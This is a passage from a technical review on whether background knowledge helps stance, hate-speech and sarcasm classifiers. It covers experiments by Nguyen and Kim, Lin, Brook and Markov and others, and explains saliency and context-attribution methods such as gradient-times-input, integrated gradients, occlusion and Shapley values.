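Wikipedia text accounted for most of the gain on VAST. On P-Stance, either addition alone barely changed RoBERTa's score and lowered ChatGPT's. RoBERTa gained the most on new targets in SemEval-2016, a set of tweets about politicians and public issues, where its macro-F1 rose from 40.9 to 57.9.

These gains may not come only from facts, because ChatGPT reads the tweet while preparing the background. In the paper's example, someone tweets at Trump to ask how "that hoax" is working out. The rewritten tweet says that the hoax "is causing bad results", and the background says that Trump often made false statements about COVID-19. Both point to the right label. Li and colleagues argue that restricting ChatGPT to the Wikipedia text prevents it from leaking its own judgement, but it can still convey a judgement through what it selects and how it summarises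 it. Such text is useful by the earlier definition, but some of its value comes from a stronger model's interpretation of the tweet.

Clark, Conforti and colleagues (2021), in *Integrating Transformers and Knowledge Graphs for Twitter Stance Detection*, put a short Wikidata description of each person or organisation in front of the tweet. With a fine-tuned RoBERTa-Large, this raised F1 on SemEval-2016 from 77.3 to 78.5. Replacing the descriptions with chains of facts that linked the tweet to the target lowered F1 to 76.1. Clark and colleagues then used the training tweets to find helpful facts, favouring links that raised the probability of the correct label and penalising the others, but F1 rose only to 76.2. On tweets about the 2020 US election, the chains without this adjustment raised F1 on neutral tweets from 62.7 to 68.3, with little change on the other labels.

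### Language models given background without training

Nguyen and Kim (2025), in *Is External Information Useful for Stance Detection with LLMs?*, tested eight language models on 12 targets from P-Stance, COVID-19-Stance and SemEval-2016. The models were two versions of Llama 3, four sizes of Qwen2.5, GPT-4o mini and Claude 3 Haiku, all much weaker than current models. The prompt contained the tweet, the target and a background text described as information that "can be helpful". This text was a Wikipedia extract, a summary of web search results, or a version of the extract that GPT-4o mini rewrote to favour or oppose the target without changing the facts.

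Averaging the results over the eight models gives these changes in accuracy, in percentage points:

| Background | COVID-19-Stance | P-Stance | SemEval-2016 | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | −5.7 | −5.3 | −2.3 | −4.4 |
| Web search | −8.5 | −5.2 | −1.4 | −5.0 |
| Wikipedia, rewritten in favour | −5.9 | −5.2 | −5.0 | −5.4 |
| Wikipedia, rewritten against | −9.3 | −9.1 | −6.1 | −8.2 |

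Adding plain Wikipedia text lowered accuracy in all 24 combinations of model and dataset. It lowered macro-F1 in 20 of them, by up to 15.7 points, and slanted text lowered it by up to 27.9 points. Both maximum drops were for Llama-3.2-3B, the weaker of the two Llama models. Larger models seem to lose less accuracy. With Wikipedia text, Qwen2.5-3B lost an average of 6.1 points and the 32B version lost 1.6.

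In the other four combinations, all on P-Stance, macro-F1 rose by 4.5 to 12.1 points while accuracy fell, probably because of how answers were scored. P-Stance has two labels, and Nguyen and Kim treat an answer such as "neutral" as invalid. Without background, Qwen2.5-14B had an accuracy of 81.7% and a macro-F1 of 54.2, about two thirds of 81.7, as one would expect if invalid answers counted as a third label with an F1 of zero. A single "neutral" could then cut a target's macro-F1 by a third, and background that stopped the model from answering "neutral" would raise it again, even if more answers were wrong. The same effect may exaggerate some of the drops in macro-F1. The 15.7-point drop was also on P-Stance, where the model's accuracy fell by 12.6 points.

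WS-BERT, which was trained with the background text, changed much less. Plain Wikipedia text changed its macro-F1 by +0.2, +1.1 and −2.3 points on the three datasets. On P-Stance the change was +1.1 whether the text was plain, favourable or hostile, as expected if the summary only moves a threshold.

### Adopting the background's stance

Nguyen and Kim explain the losses by a tendency to repeat the stance of the background. To measure it, they first asked each model what stance the background text itself took. Call that stance $s$. Write $M(x \mid t)$ for the model's label for tweet $x$ with background $t$, and $M(x \mid \varnothing)$ for its label without background. The *net adoption rate* is

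$$\text{NAR} = P\big(M(x \mid t) = s\big) - P\big(M(x \mid \varnothing) = s\big)$$

It is positive if the model gives the background's stance more often when the background is present. The *harmful adoption rate* covers only tweets whose label switched to $s$. With $y$ for the correct label,

$$\text{HAR} = P(\text{switched to } s,\; y \neq s) - P(\text{switched to } s,\; y = s)$$

Suppose a model classifies the background on school closures as favourable. It labels 80 of 200 tweets "favor" without the background. Adding the background switches 30 tweets to "favor" and 10 away from it, which raises the total to 100, so the net adoption rate is 20/200, or 10%. If 21 of the 30 switches to "favor" are wrong and 9 are right, the harmful adoption rate is (21 − 9)/200, or 6%.

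The researchers computed both rates for four of the models on all three datasets. The mean net adoption rate was positive in 11 of the 12 model-dataset combinations, and the mean harmful rate was positive in all 12. So in most cases, predictions moved towards the stance of the background text.

The harmful rate is less informative than it looks. When a usually accurate model doesn't answer "favor", "favor" is usually wrong, so even random switches to it would mostly be mistakes. The rate ignores switches away from $s$. With three labels, it also counts some switches from one wrong answer to another, which don't affect accuracy.

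The rewritten extracts give more direct evidence that slant matters, since the hostile versions lowered accuracy nearly twice as much as the originals. But the model's adoption of the text's slant can't fully explain the pattern. In the SemEval-2016 test set, 57% of the tweets oppose their target, so a drift towards "against" should lower accuracy less than a drift towards "favor". Yet the hostile text lowered it slightly more than the favorable text, by 6.1 points compared with 5.0. Some of the loss may come from the dilution and formatting effects seen in other models. The experiment had no condition with a neutral, unrelated text or with the introductory sentence alone, so it can't separate these causes.

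In a further test, the prompts asked for step-by-step reasoning and told the models not to adopt the background's stance automatically, but scores still fell in most cases. Averaged over the kinds of background, the largest drop in F1 was 16.7 points without worked examples in the prompt and 9.5 points with them.

### What fine-tuning removed

WS-BERT is a different kind of network from the language models and was also trained with the background, so comparing them doesn't separate the effects of these two differences. To separate them, Nguyen and Kim fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B with background in the input. They used LoRA, which keeps the original weights unchanged and trains small added matrices called adapters. An adapter's *rank* sets its size. At each of two ranks, they trained 48 adapters for different combinations of model, target and kind of background, and compared each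 result with that for the same model and target without background.

| | Before fine-tuning | Rank 16, three epochs | Rank 32, three epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean change in accuracy | −3.28 | −0.07 | −0.41 |
| Mean change in macro-F1 | −2.21 | −0.43 | −0.59 |
| Combinations with lower accuracy | 32 of 48 | 20 of 48 | 25 of 48 |
| Combinations with lower macro-F1 | 31 of 48 | 25 of 48 | 25 of 48 |

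The paper concludes that fine-tuning reduces the harm without eliminating it, citing the 25 of 48 rank-32 adapters that still scored lower with the background text. But about 24 would score lower by chance even if the background had no effect. The mean changes are also small compared with their uncertainty. For macro-F1 at rank 32, the mean change was −0.59 and the standard deviation across combinations was 2.36. That gives a standard error of about 0.34, so the mean is less than two standard errors from zero. The real uncertainty is larger because many combinations share a target or a model. These results are good evidence that the background brought no benefit after fine-tuning, but only weak evidence that it still did harm.

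This design left little room for background text to help. Each adapter trained on a single target with a single kind of background, so it saw the same background text in every example. It could learn to ignore that text but not how to use background in general. Training one adapter on many targets, as VAST allows, would better test whether fine-tuning can produce a gain.

### Entity descriptions for hate speech

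Hate speech often relies on references that outsiders miss. In *Leveraging World Knowledge in Implicit Hate Speech Detection*, Lin (2022) used a program to find the names in a tweet and appended the first two sentences of each name's Wikipedia page. A fixed encoder, Sentence-BERT, turned the combined text into one vector, and a small network classified it. The tweets came from Latent Hatred, a dataset of posts from extremist accounts.

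Adding descriptions raised F1 from 65% to 75% for classifying tweets as hateful or not hateful. But it lowered F1 from 52% to 41% for sorting implicitly hateful tweets into six types, such as irony, threats and incitement. Scores fell by 7 to 13 points for all six types, and irony had the lowest score at 20%. This may be because a name like the Ku Klux Klan suggests that a tweet is hateful without indicating which type of hate it expresses.

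The encoder probably contributed to the loss. The version of Sentence-BERT that Lin used averages the vectors of all the tokens, so with a 17-token tweet and a 51-token description, the tweet supplies only a quarter of the average. Because the encoder was fixed, training couldn't adjust it to give the tweet more weight.

Some descriptions were also about the wrong thing. In a tweet that called Charlottesville "just the beginning", the program linked the name to the city, and the added text gave the city's population. The classifier chose "threatening". When Lin replaced this text with a description of the 2017 white supremacist rally there, the prediction changed to the correct label, incitement. The content of a description can therefore affect the prediction, but we can't tell how often, because Lin chose examples that the classifier had got wrong and corrected them by hand.

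Brook and Markov (2025) tried to reproduce the 10-point gain in *Leveraging LLMs for Context-Aware Implicit Textual and Multimodal Hate Speech Detection*, but the same kind of description lowered macro-F1 from 0.72 to 0.70 on the two-way task and from 0.51 to 0.47 on the six-way task. They used a newer encoder and all 21,480 posts, 38% of them hateful, whereas Lin used 12,143 posts, 52% of them hateful. Either difference could have affected the result.

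Their check of the name-finding program makes the original gain harder to explain, because the program found a name in only 45% of posts. If the rate was similar in Lin's data and the other posts were unaffected, accuracy on posts with descriptions must have risen by about 22 points. The program also did poorly on lower-case names. For a post about "trump" and foreign workers, it supplied the definition of a trump in card games. In a sample of 100 posts, 18 of the 79 links it made were wrong, and it missed 28 other names.

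### Background written by a language model

Brook and Markov replaced the descriptions with a paragraph of context that Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote for each post. They averaged every result over ten runs.

| Input to the classifier | Hateful or not | Six types |
|---|---|---|
| Post alone | 0.72 | 0.51 |
| Post and context joined as text | 0.73 | 0.53 |
| Post and context encoded separately | 0.75 | 0.53 |
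| Context vector inserted into the post's encoder | 0.71 | 0.47 |
| Post rewritten to include the context | 0.71 | 0.49 |
| Gemini's own label, no classifier | 0.70 | 0.26 |

Generated context helped on both tasks, but only when the post's wording or vector stayed intact. The contexts averaged 78 tokens and the posts 17, so the post made up only a small part of the input when the two were joined as text. Encoding them separately, much as INJECT does, avoids this.

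As with KASD, some of the gain may come from adding a second model's judgment of the post. Brook and Markov's prompt for context didn't mention hate speech, but it asked for implicit meaning and sarcasm. In one context, Gemini wrote that many definitions would count the post's message as hate speech. Gemini's own labels were no better than the baseline's on the two-way task, but its judgment can still improve the classifier if the two make different mistakes.

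The gain was larger on misogynistic memes, where macro-F1 rose from 0.79 to 0.85. The classifier without context received the meme's words and a one-sentence description of the image, but Gemini saw the image itself when it wrote the context. The context could therefore contain evidence that the words and description lacked.

The average improved, but the classifier also made many new errors. With separately encoded context, it missed 158 hateful posts that it had caught without context, and wrongly flagged 187 harmless ones that it had previously passed. These 345 errors make up 8% of the test set. Some of the missed posts were short and openly hateful, and the neutral explanation seems to have made them look descriptive. One of the wrongly flagged posts warned people against joining an extremist movement, and its context described the movement's ideology.

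### Stance prompting in 2026

Beck, Yazdani and colleagues (2026) report in *Contextualized Prompting For Stance Detection On Social Media* that prompted models can also benefit from background. They tested four models of 14 to 32 billion parameters on four Twitter datasets. GPT-4o mini wrote two kinds of background: a short description of the target, which was the same for every tweet, and an explanation of the target in the context of each tweet.

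The general description worked better than the tweet-specific one. Without example tweets in the prompt, it raised macro-F1 on SemEval-2016 by an average of 5.1 points, while the tweet-specific one lowered it by 2.2. Counts for GPT-OSS-20B, one of the models, show how many labels changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right.

| Dataset (tweets) | Target description: corrected / made wrong | Tweet-specific context: corrected / made wrong |
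|---|---|---|
| German COVID-19 measures (3,046) | 289 / 175 | 193 / 410 |
| COVID-19-Stance (1,017) | 125 / 65 | 150 / 111 |
| SemEval-2016 (859) | 114 / 73 | 147 / 120 |
| Company mergers (9,263) | 738 / 746 | 680 / 1,321 |

The target description changed whether the answer was right for 16% of the merger tweets, but overall accuracy barely changed. On SemEval-2016, the tweet-specific context corrected more answers than the target description did, but it also introduced more errors.

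Beck and colleagues found that the wrong answers introduced by the tweet-specific context were mostly for or against the target, not neutral. On three of the datasets, the harm came from context that contained opinionated words. This agrees with the adoption that Nguyen and Kim measured. Adding ten other tweets by the same person also pushed predictions away from neutral, and changed macro-F1 by between −6.5 and +4.5 points. The harm didn't grow steadily with the length of those tweets, so length alone doesn't explain it.

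A fixed description helped here, although a fixed Wikipedia extract had hurt before. Qwen2.5-32B, the one model in both experiments, lost 1.8 points of macro-F1 on SemEval-2016 with the extract. With the description, the four models gained an average of 5.1 points with a standard deviation of 1.4, so each must have gained at least 2.6. The choice of model therefore can't explain the reversal, which must come from the background text, the wording of the prompt or the selection of tweets. The descriptions were limited to 200 tokens, and Beck and colleagues could use only about a fifth of the SemEval-2016 tweets, those whose author details were still available.

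In *Zero-shot Tweet-Level Stance Detection*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) used knowledge to edit the tweet instead of adding text beside it. Their system, KIRP, uses a knowledge graph to fill in missing references and create variants of a tweet, for example by replacing "golf courses" with "football fields". A language model then generates an argument for each possible label, and a smaller network classifies the result. On Japanese tweets, removing the graph lowered F1 from 79.2 to 73.2. But this also removed the variants, which serve as extra training data, so the drop doesn't measure the value of the facts alone. Variants with randomly chosen replacements would have been a useful control.

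### Conditions for a gain

Three conditions have direct experimental support. Training with the background present removed most or all of the harm in Nguyen and Kim's adapters, though it produced no gain. Neutral wording also mattered, since rewriting the same extracts in hostile language increased the losses. Keeping the post separate from the background worked best in Brook and Markov's two-way task, although they tested this only with fixed encoders.

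It is less certain whether background text helps more on new targets. WS-BERT and KASD produced their largest gains on new targets, but a shift in threshold could explain some of WS-BERT's gain, and KASD used ChatGPT. In the INJECT experiments, which used only new targets, concatenated knowledge lowered the average score.

Background may help when a text depends on a fact the model doesn't know. The gains on VAST's obscure targets fit this inference, but none of these studies tested it, because none sorted examples by what the model already knew. One could first ask a language model for the relevant fact, then compare the effect of background on examples where it answered correctly and examples where it didn't.

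How well the background fits the post seems to matter more than the number of labels. Lin's results suggest that background helps with broad labels and hurts with fine ones, but the later experiments don't support this. In those experiments, entity descriptions lowered scores on both, and generated context raised them.

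## How to compute saliency for the knowledge part of the input

Comparing accuracy with and without background text shows whether the text helped on average. A saliency score estimates how much of the classifier's output on a single message came from the background. Computing the score involves several choices, some of which can change its sign.

### Which output to explain

Every saliency method explains one number $f$ that the network computes from its input. With two labels, the best choice of $f$ is usually the decision margin, the difference between the two logits, because its sign determines the prediction. A single logit is less informative, since background knowledge that raises both logits equally would get a high score without affecting the prediction.

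One can also explain the loss. If $m_y$ is the margin in favour of the correct label $y$, the loss is $\log(1 + e^{-m_y})$ and its gradient is

$$\nabla L = -(1 - p(y))\,\nabla m_y$$

Because of the minus sign, a positive score now means that the knowledge does harm. The factor $1 - p(y)$ is 0.01 when the correct label has a probability of 99%, and 0.9 when it has 10%. An average of loss gradients therefore gives a badly misclassified message 90 times the weight of a confidently correct one, even if the knowledge had the same effect on both margins. The loss also requires the correct label, which is unknown for a new message.

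Within one message, the factor is the same for every token, so the knowledge's share of the total doesn't change. This also holds when explaining the probability instead of the margin. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (Bastings, Ebert and colleagues, 2021) compared probabilities with logits on text classifiers and found a clear difference only for integrated gradients, which averages gradients over many inputs whose factors vary.

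### Gradient-times-input

Let $x_i$ be the vector of token $i$. Its gradient-times-input score is

$$s_i = x_i \cdot \nabla_{x_i} f(x)$$

Scoring all the tokens takes one forward pass and one backward pass, the least computation of any standard method. Each token's score estimates how much $f$ would fall if the token's vector shrank to zero, assuming the gradient stayed constant as the vector shrank.

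That assumption holds for a linear model but can fail badly for other models. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of a function that rises from 0 at $x = 0$ to 1 at $x = 1$ and stays flat after that. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, so the input gets a score of zero even though it accounts for the whole output. The same can happen with a classifier that is already certain of its label.

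Products cause a different error, making the scores add up to the wrong total. Suppose $f = t \cdot k$, where $t$ comes from the text, $k$ comes from the knowledge, and both equal 1. Each gets a score of 1, so the scores add up to 2, but the output is 1. Attention contains such products because it multiplies value vectors by weights that also depend on the input. *XAI for Transformers* (Ali, Schnake and colleagues, 2022) shows that the scores going into an attention head generally don't add up to the scores coming out.

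They found a worse problem in LayerNorm, the step in a transformer that subtracts the mean from a set of numbers and divides by their standard deviation. Doubling the input of LayerNorm leaves its output almost unchanged. Gradient-times-input measures the response to exactly that kind of scaling, so the total score shrinks by a factor of

$$\frac{\varepsilon}{\varepsilon + \text{Var}[x]}$$

where $\varepsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. With a variance of 1 and $\varepsilon = 0.00001$, only 0.001% of the total is left. BERT applies LayerNorm to each token's summed embedding before the first layer. Scores computed ahead of that step should therefore be close to zero for every token, whatever the token does, and it is safer to take the gradient after it.

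Ali and colleagues' remedy is to treat the attention weights and LayerNorm's divisor as constants when computing the gradient. This takes a few changes to the code and no extra computation. The drawback for irrelevant knowledge is that its score then leaves out attention dilution, which works through the weights. For example, a sentence that added no content of its own but halved the attention left for the text would score about zero.

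### Integrated gradients

Integrated gradients, which Sundararajan and colleagues introduced, deal with flat regions by averaging the gradient along a straight line from a baseline input $x'$ to the real one:

$$s_i = (x_i - x'_i) \cdot \int_0^1 \nabla_{x_i} f\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)\, d\alpha$$

All the token scores add up to $f(x) - f(x')$, a property called *completeness*. In practice, one approximates the integral with an average over evenly spaced points, each of which needs its own forward and backward pass. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually bring the sum within 5% of $f(x) - f(x')$, and recommend checking the sum.

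The baseline should represent the absence of information. Sundararajan and colleagues suggest a vector of zeros for each token, and others have used the vectors of BERT's mask or padding tokens. For BERT, Bastings and colleagues found that this choice mattered much more than increasing the number of points from 100 to 1,000. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, note that other researchers found counterexamples to the original claim that the method is unique. They give four sets of conditions under which it is unique, but these take the baseline as given, so they don't help in choosing one.

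With background knowledge there is a further decision, which is whether the text should start from the baseline too. If the text keeps its real vectors and only the knowledge moves, completeness means that the knowledge scores add up to

$$f(\text{text}, \text{knowledge}) - f(\text{text}, \text{baseline})$$

Two forward passes are enough to compute that number, so the gradients are needed only to divide it among the knowledge tokens. If the text also starts from the baseline, the method splits the credit for their joint effect between the text and the knowledge. In the example $f = t \cdot k$, the knowledge gets 1 if the text stays fixed and 0.5 if both change from their baselines.

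### Occlusion

Occlusion removes the knowledge and measures the difference:

$$s_K = f(\text{text}, \text{knowledge}) - f(\text{text}, \text{knowledge removed})$$

This takes two forward passes for the whole segment and assumes nothing about gradients. Scoring the knowledge tokens one at a time takes one more pass per token, and those scores needn't add up to the segment's score. If two background sentences state the same fact, removing either one may leave the prediction unchanged even though removing both changes it. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona et al., 2017) shows the same effect in images, where covering larger patches produced a different attribution map. To measure reliance on the knowledge as a whole, one should remove all of it at once.

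Ancona and colleagues also show that the three methods are closely related. Zeroing one input changes the output by that input times its average gradient between zero and its real value, with the other inputs held fixed. Integrated gradients average the gradient while all the inputs change together, and gradient-times-input uses only the gradient at the inputs' real values. In a linear model with a zero baseline, all three methods give the same result.

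The saliency score also depends on how the knowledge is removed. Deleting it leaves all the attention to the text, so the score includes dilution as well as content. Replacing the knowledge tokens with zero vectors leaves them in the sequence, where they can still take attention. Swapping in an unrelated sentence of the same length keeps the format and much of the dilution, so the difference mainly reflects content. If the classifier was trained only on inputs with knowledge, a swap also avoids an unfamiliar kind of input. The choice of removal method can also affect which saliency method looks best. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026), which scores the internal parts of language models, reports that gradient methods did well when the test swapped parts for other values, but the same methods did much worse when it set the parts to zero.

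### From token scores to one score

Each token's gradient is a vector that must be reduced to a single number. Gradient-times-input takes its dot product with the token's input vector, which can be positive or negative. Other methods use only the gradient, taking the average of its components, the sum of their absolute values (the L1 norm), or its length (the L2 norm). In one film review that Bastings and colleagues gave to BERT, the word "eastwood" had the highest score by the L2 norm and the lowest by gradient-times-input. The L2 norm was much better than the average at finding clue words that the researchers had planted in BERT's training data. But the L2 norm is never negative, so it can show that the output is sensitive to the knowledge but not which label the knowledge favours.

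The next step is to combine the token scores into one score for each segment, by summing or averaging them. Suppose 20 text tokens score 0.05 each and 80 knowledge tokens score 0.01 each. The sums are 1.0 and 0.8, so the knowledge has 44% of the total saliency. But its average score per token is only a fifth of the text's. The same token scores can therefore suggest that the classifier relies heavily on the knowledge or nearly ignores it, depending on whether they are summed or averaged.

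The sum is the better measure of how much the output depends on the segment, while the mean is better for comparing sources of different lengths. A share is hard to interpret without the token counts. If all 100 tokens had equal scores, the knowledge would have an 80% share, so 44% is low for its length. Extending the knowledge to 240 tokens at the same score per token would raise its share to 71%, even though no token would be more influential than before.

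The result also depends on whether the token scores are summed with their signs or as absolute values. If half of the 80 knowledge tokens score +0.01 and half score −0.01, the signed sum is zero and the absolute sum is 0.8. The signed sum estimates the net push towards a label, but a value near zero can hide strong opposing effects, which is a reason to report both sums. The absolute sum includes those effects, but it grows with length even when the scores are pure noise, so long irrelevant passages will tend to look important. The separator token should count as knowledge if it is there only because the knowledge is.

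### Shapley values for two segments

Occlusion starts from the full input and asks what changes when the knowledge goes. One could equally start from nothing and ask what the knowledge adds. The *Shapley value*, which comes from game theory, averages a segment's effect over every order in which the segments could arrive. With many segments this is expensive, but text and knowledge have only two possible orders:

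$$\phi_K = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[f(K) - f(\varnothing)\big] + \tfrac{1}{2}\big[f(T,K) - f(T)\big]$$

Here $T$ is the text, $K$ is the knowledge, and $\varnothing$ is an input with neither. Computing the exact value therefore takes four runs of the model and no gradients.

Suppose $f$ is the probability of the correct label, with these results:

$$f(\varnothing) = 0.50,\quad f(T) = 0.80,\quad f(K) = 0.60,\quad f(T,K) = 0.70$$

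The four runs give several different numbers for the knowledge.

| Measure | Calculation | Value | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaving the knowledge out | 0.70 − 0.80 | −0.10 | What does the knowledge do for a classifier that already has the text? |
| Knowledge alone | 0.60 − 0.50 | +0.10 | Does the knowledge favour the correct label by itself? |
| Shapley value | ½(0.10) + ½(−0.10) | 0 | How much of the total change from an empty input should the knowledge get credit for? |
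| Interaction | 0.70 − 0.80 − 0.60 + 0.50 | −0.20 | Does the effect of the knowledge depend on the text being there? |

The text's Shapley value is 0.20, which accounts for the entire rise from 0.50 to 0.70. The knowledge lowered performance by 10 percentage points, but a reader given only Shapley values would conclude that it made no difference. Someone deciding whether to keep supplying the knowledge needs the leave-one-out figure, because the classifier will always have the text.

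The Shapley value of zero also depends on the scale of $f$. If $f$ is the margin instead of the probability, the four values are 0, 1.39, 0.41 and 0.85, in the same order as above. The knowledge's Shapley value is then −0.07, and its leave-one-out score is −0.54. So an exact zero on one scale is not evidence that the classifier ignored the knowledge.

Two of the four runs also leave out the text, and a classifier has usually never been given input without it. Sundararajan and colleagues raise this concern about Shapley values in general, since some combinations of real input and baseline may be very different from the training data. The leave-one-out score doesn't use the runs without text.

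### Averages over a dataset

Averaging the change in margin over all messages can hide a large effect. If a test set has 500 sarcastic and 500 sincere messages, and the knowledge shifts every margin by 0.5 towards "sarcastic", the correct label's margin rises by 0.5 on the sarcastic messages and falls by 0.5 on the sincere ones. The average change is then zero, even though every margin changed. Averaging separately for each correct label reveals the bias.

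The average also can't show how many predictions changed, since that depends on how many margins were already close to zero. A useful report therefore includes the average effect for each class, the flip rate, and how many flips corrected errors.

Another problem with gradient scores is that their scale varies from one example to the next. *Understanding Text Classification Data and Models Using Aggregated Input Salience* (Ebert, Jakobovits and Filippova, 2023) rescales each example's vector of scores to a standard length before combining them. This stops a few examples from dominating, but it also discards the size of the effect. Knowledge that scores 0.008 when the text scores 0.010 gets the same 44% share of the total as knowledge that scores 0.8 when the text scores 1.0.

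Ebert and colleagues also analysed each predicted label separately and grouped examples with similar scores. Among 2,500 film reviews that BERT had classified as negative, the top terms in most groups were words like "terrible" and "boring". In one group, about 5% of the reviews, they were numbers and a slash, because those reviews contained ratings such as "3 / 10" that revealed the label. Averaging over all the reviews would probably have hidden this. Grouping knowledge scores this way could show whether a classifier relies on its background knowledge only for certain kinds of message.

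### Attribution methods for large language models

Two or four runs are usually enough for a classifier with one block of knowledge. Scoring many passages separately takes more computation. Most recent work on this problem, called *context attribution*, concerns large language models that generate text.

One common approach removes random sets of passages, records the output each time, and fits a linear function to the results. The coefficients are the scores. Xu, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Training a Utility-based Retriever Through Shared Context Attribution for Retrieval-Augmented Language Models*, use a regression of this kind:

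$$\hat{\alpha} = \arg\min_{\alpha} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \left(z_i - \alpha^\top v_i\right)^2 + \lambda \lVert \alpha \rVert^2$$

The vector $v_i$ records which passages were present in run $i$, $z_i$ is the sum of the logits of the correct answer's tokens, and $\lambda$ sets the penalty on large scores. On three question-answering datasets with ten passages per question, the scores ranked the useful passages high, reaching at least about 80% of the maximum ranking quality. Interactions between passages affect the scores because the method tests different combinations, but each passage still gets one averaged score. With two segments, all four combinations and no penalty, each segment's coefficient is exactly its Shapley value, so a linear fit would also give the knowledge a score of zero in the example where it did harm.

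Computing exact Shapley values for $n$ passages takes $2^n$ runs. *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (2026) uses at most ten runs per passage as a rule of thumb, so ten passages take at most 100 runs instead of 1,024. Its calculation treats the passages as independent, which the paper calls unrealistic because passages retrieved for the same question tend to overlap. *MaxShapley* (2025) avoids repeated runs by having a language model split the finished answer into key points and judge how well each source supports each point, then computing Shapley values from those judgements. This method balanced efficiency and quality better than leave-one-out or sampled Shapley values, but it measures whether a source supports the answer, not whether the source influenced it.

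Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, move most of the cost to a single training stage. Their method, AT2, scores a segment $s$ by the attention it receives, with a learned weight for each head $h$ in each layer $\ell$:

$$\text{score}(s) = \sum_{\ell,h} \theta_{\ell h}\, A_{\ell h}(s)$$

Averaging attention equally over all heads worked for some models and failed for others. AT2 instead learns the weights $\theta$ by predicting the effects of random removals on 2,000 examples with 32 removals each, which takes about 64,000 forward passes. After that, scoring a new example takes less than half the time of one forward pass. The scores predicted the effects of removals about as well as linear fits, which need at least 32 passes for every example, so AT2 takes less total compute after roughly 2,000 examples.

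Liaw, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution*, estimate every leave-one-out score with a number of model calls that doesn't grow with prompt length. They gradually turn down the attention to each part of the prompt and expand the output as a power series in those reductions. They compute the first term exactly with an ordinary gradient and use random combinations of the parts to estimate the higher terms, which gradient methods leave out. The error guarantee requires the higher terms to shrink quickly, and halving the permitted error roughly doubles the number of calls. Each call takes more computation than an ordinary run because it computes derivatives. The only experiment used a small Llama model and a prompt with 12 passages, and Liaw and colleagues say that removing each passage in turn may be faster for a prompt of that size.

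Saliency methods need another extension for language models that reason before answering, because background knowledge can affect the answer indirectly by influencing the reasoning. Methods that add up only the prompt's direct effects miss this influence. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) traces it through the generated words. A fine-tuned classifier doesn't need this extension because it produces its label in one step.

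Estimating removal effects with less computation doesn't settle what a low score means. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (Trinh, Zhu and Szyller, 2026) tested three language models before and after fine-tuning them on a collection of cybersecurity texts. Each question came with six supporting passages, three from that collection and three from texts the models hadn't trained on. Four attribution methods ranked the passages quite differently before and after fine-tuning, and agreement between the two rankings was 0.34 to 0.56 on a scale from 0 to 1. For the three methods that measure changes in the response's probability, scores generally fell after fine-tuning, since removing a passage matters less if the model has already learned its content. The comparison included no model fine-tuned on unrelated text, so some of the disagreement may come from fine-tuning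 itself rather than from the knowledge it added.

Trinh and colleagues treat the low scores as errors because a passage still supports the answer when the model already knows it. That objection is fair if the scores are used to choose citations. But if they are used to test whether background improves a classifier's predictions, a fact the classifier already knows should score low. Trinh and colleagues also propose measuring whether answers are correct with all the passages, with none, with only the highest-scoring ones, and with those removed. These four conditions show whether the selected passages are enough for a correct answer and whether the model can do without them, neither of which a change in probability alone shows.

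## The sarcasm experiment: commonsense knowledge that the classifier barely used

Basu Roy Chowdhury and Chaturvedi used gradient-times-input and occlusion to test whether a sarcasm classifier relied on the sentences it received from COMET. The classifier barely relied on them and was no more accurate than one without them. They also concluded that the sentences hurt performance on sincere messages, which is hard to reconcile with such low reliance.

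### How the classifier received the knowledge

Each message came with two lines from COMET, one about what the person wants and one about the result. COMET's raw output is a fragment such as "to save money", so a program put the subject of the message in front and had BERT fill in a missing word, making a sentence like "They wanted to save money".

DistilBERT, a smaller and faster version of BERT, turned the message and each of the two lines into a vector of 768 numbers. These three vectors became the nodes of a small graph, with edges between the message and each line but none between the lines. A graph network called GraphSAGE then updated each node using its neighbours. In its common form, the update is

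$$h_i' = \sigma\left(W_1 h_i + W_2 \cdot \frac{1}{|N(i)|}\sum_{j \in N(i)} h_j\right)$$

where $N(i)$ is the set of nodes with an edge into node $i$, $W_1$ and $W_2$ are learned matrices and $\sigma$ is a nonlinear function. A final feed-forward network predicted the label from the three updated vectors. The baseline was DistilBERT with a feed-forward network and no knowledge.

The message is already a single vector when the model combines it with the COMET lines. The lines therefore can't draw attention away from the message's words inside DistilBERT, so attention dilution can't explain a loss of accuracy here. The lines also can't help DistilBERT interpret a particular word in the message.

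### Accuracy with and without COMET

The experiment used three datasets with equal numbers of sarcastic and sincere examples. The first contains headlines from the satirical site *The Onion* and from *HuffPost*. The second contains tweets from SemEval 2018, a competition on detecting irony, and the third contains Reddit comments without the conversations they came from. The accuracies are averages over five random splits into training and test data.

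| | Headlines | SemEval irony | Reddit |
|---|---|---|---|
| No knowledge | 96.13% | 69.09% | 67.95% |
| COMET, edges in both directions | 96.16% | 67.88% | 67.50% |
| COMET, edges from message to knowledge | 96.14% | 68.66% | 67.35% |
| COMET, edges from knowledge to message | 96.18% | 68.40% | 67.54% |

Adding knowledge made no difference on headlines, where the baseline was already nearly perfect. On the other two datasets, all three versions with knowledge scored 0.4 to 1.2 points lower than the baseline. These six differences aren't independent evidence, because the three versions share the same data and baseline. The paper reports no spread across the five splits and describes the two models as performing on a par. A different design that combined the COMET vectors through attention did no better.

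### The two saliency tests

The gradient test measured how strongly each of the 768 numbers in each vector affected the loss. In the resulting map, some features of the message stood out, while those of the two COMET lines all had similar scores. Basu Roy Chowdhury and Chaturvedi took this as a sign that the classifier had learned which features of the message mattered but not which features of the knowledge did.

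The map gives only a rough impression because the researchers rescaled the scores to between 0 and 1 and averaged neighbouring features to make it readable. The paper reports no total for each vector.

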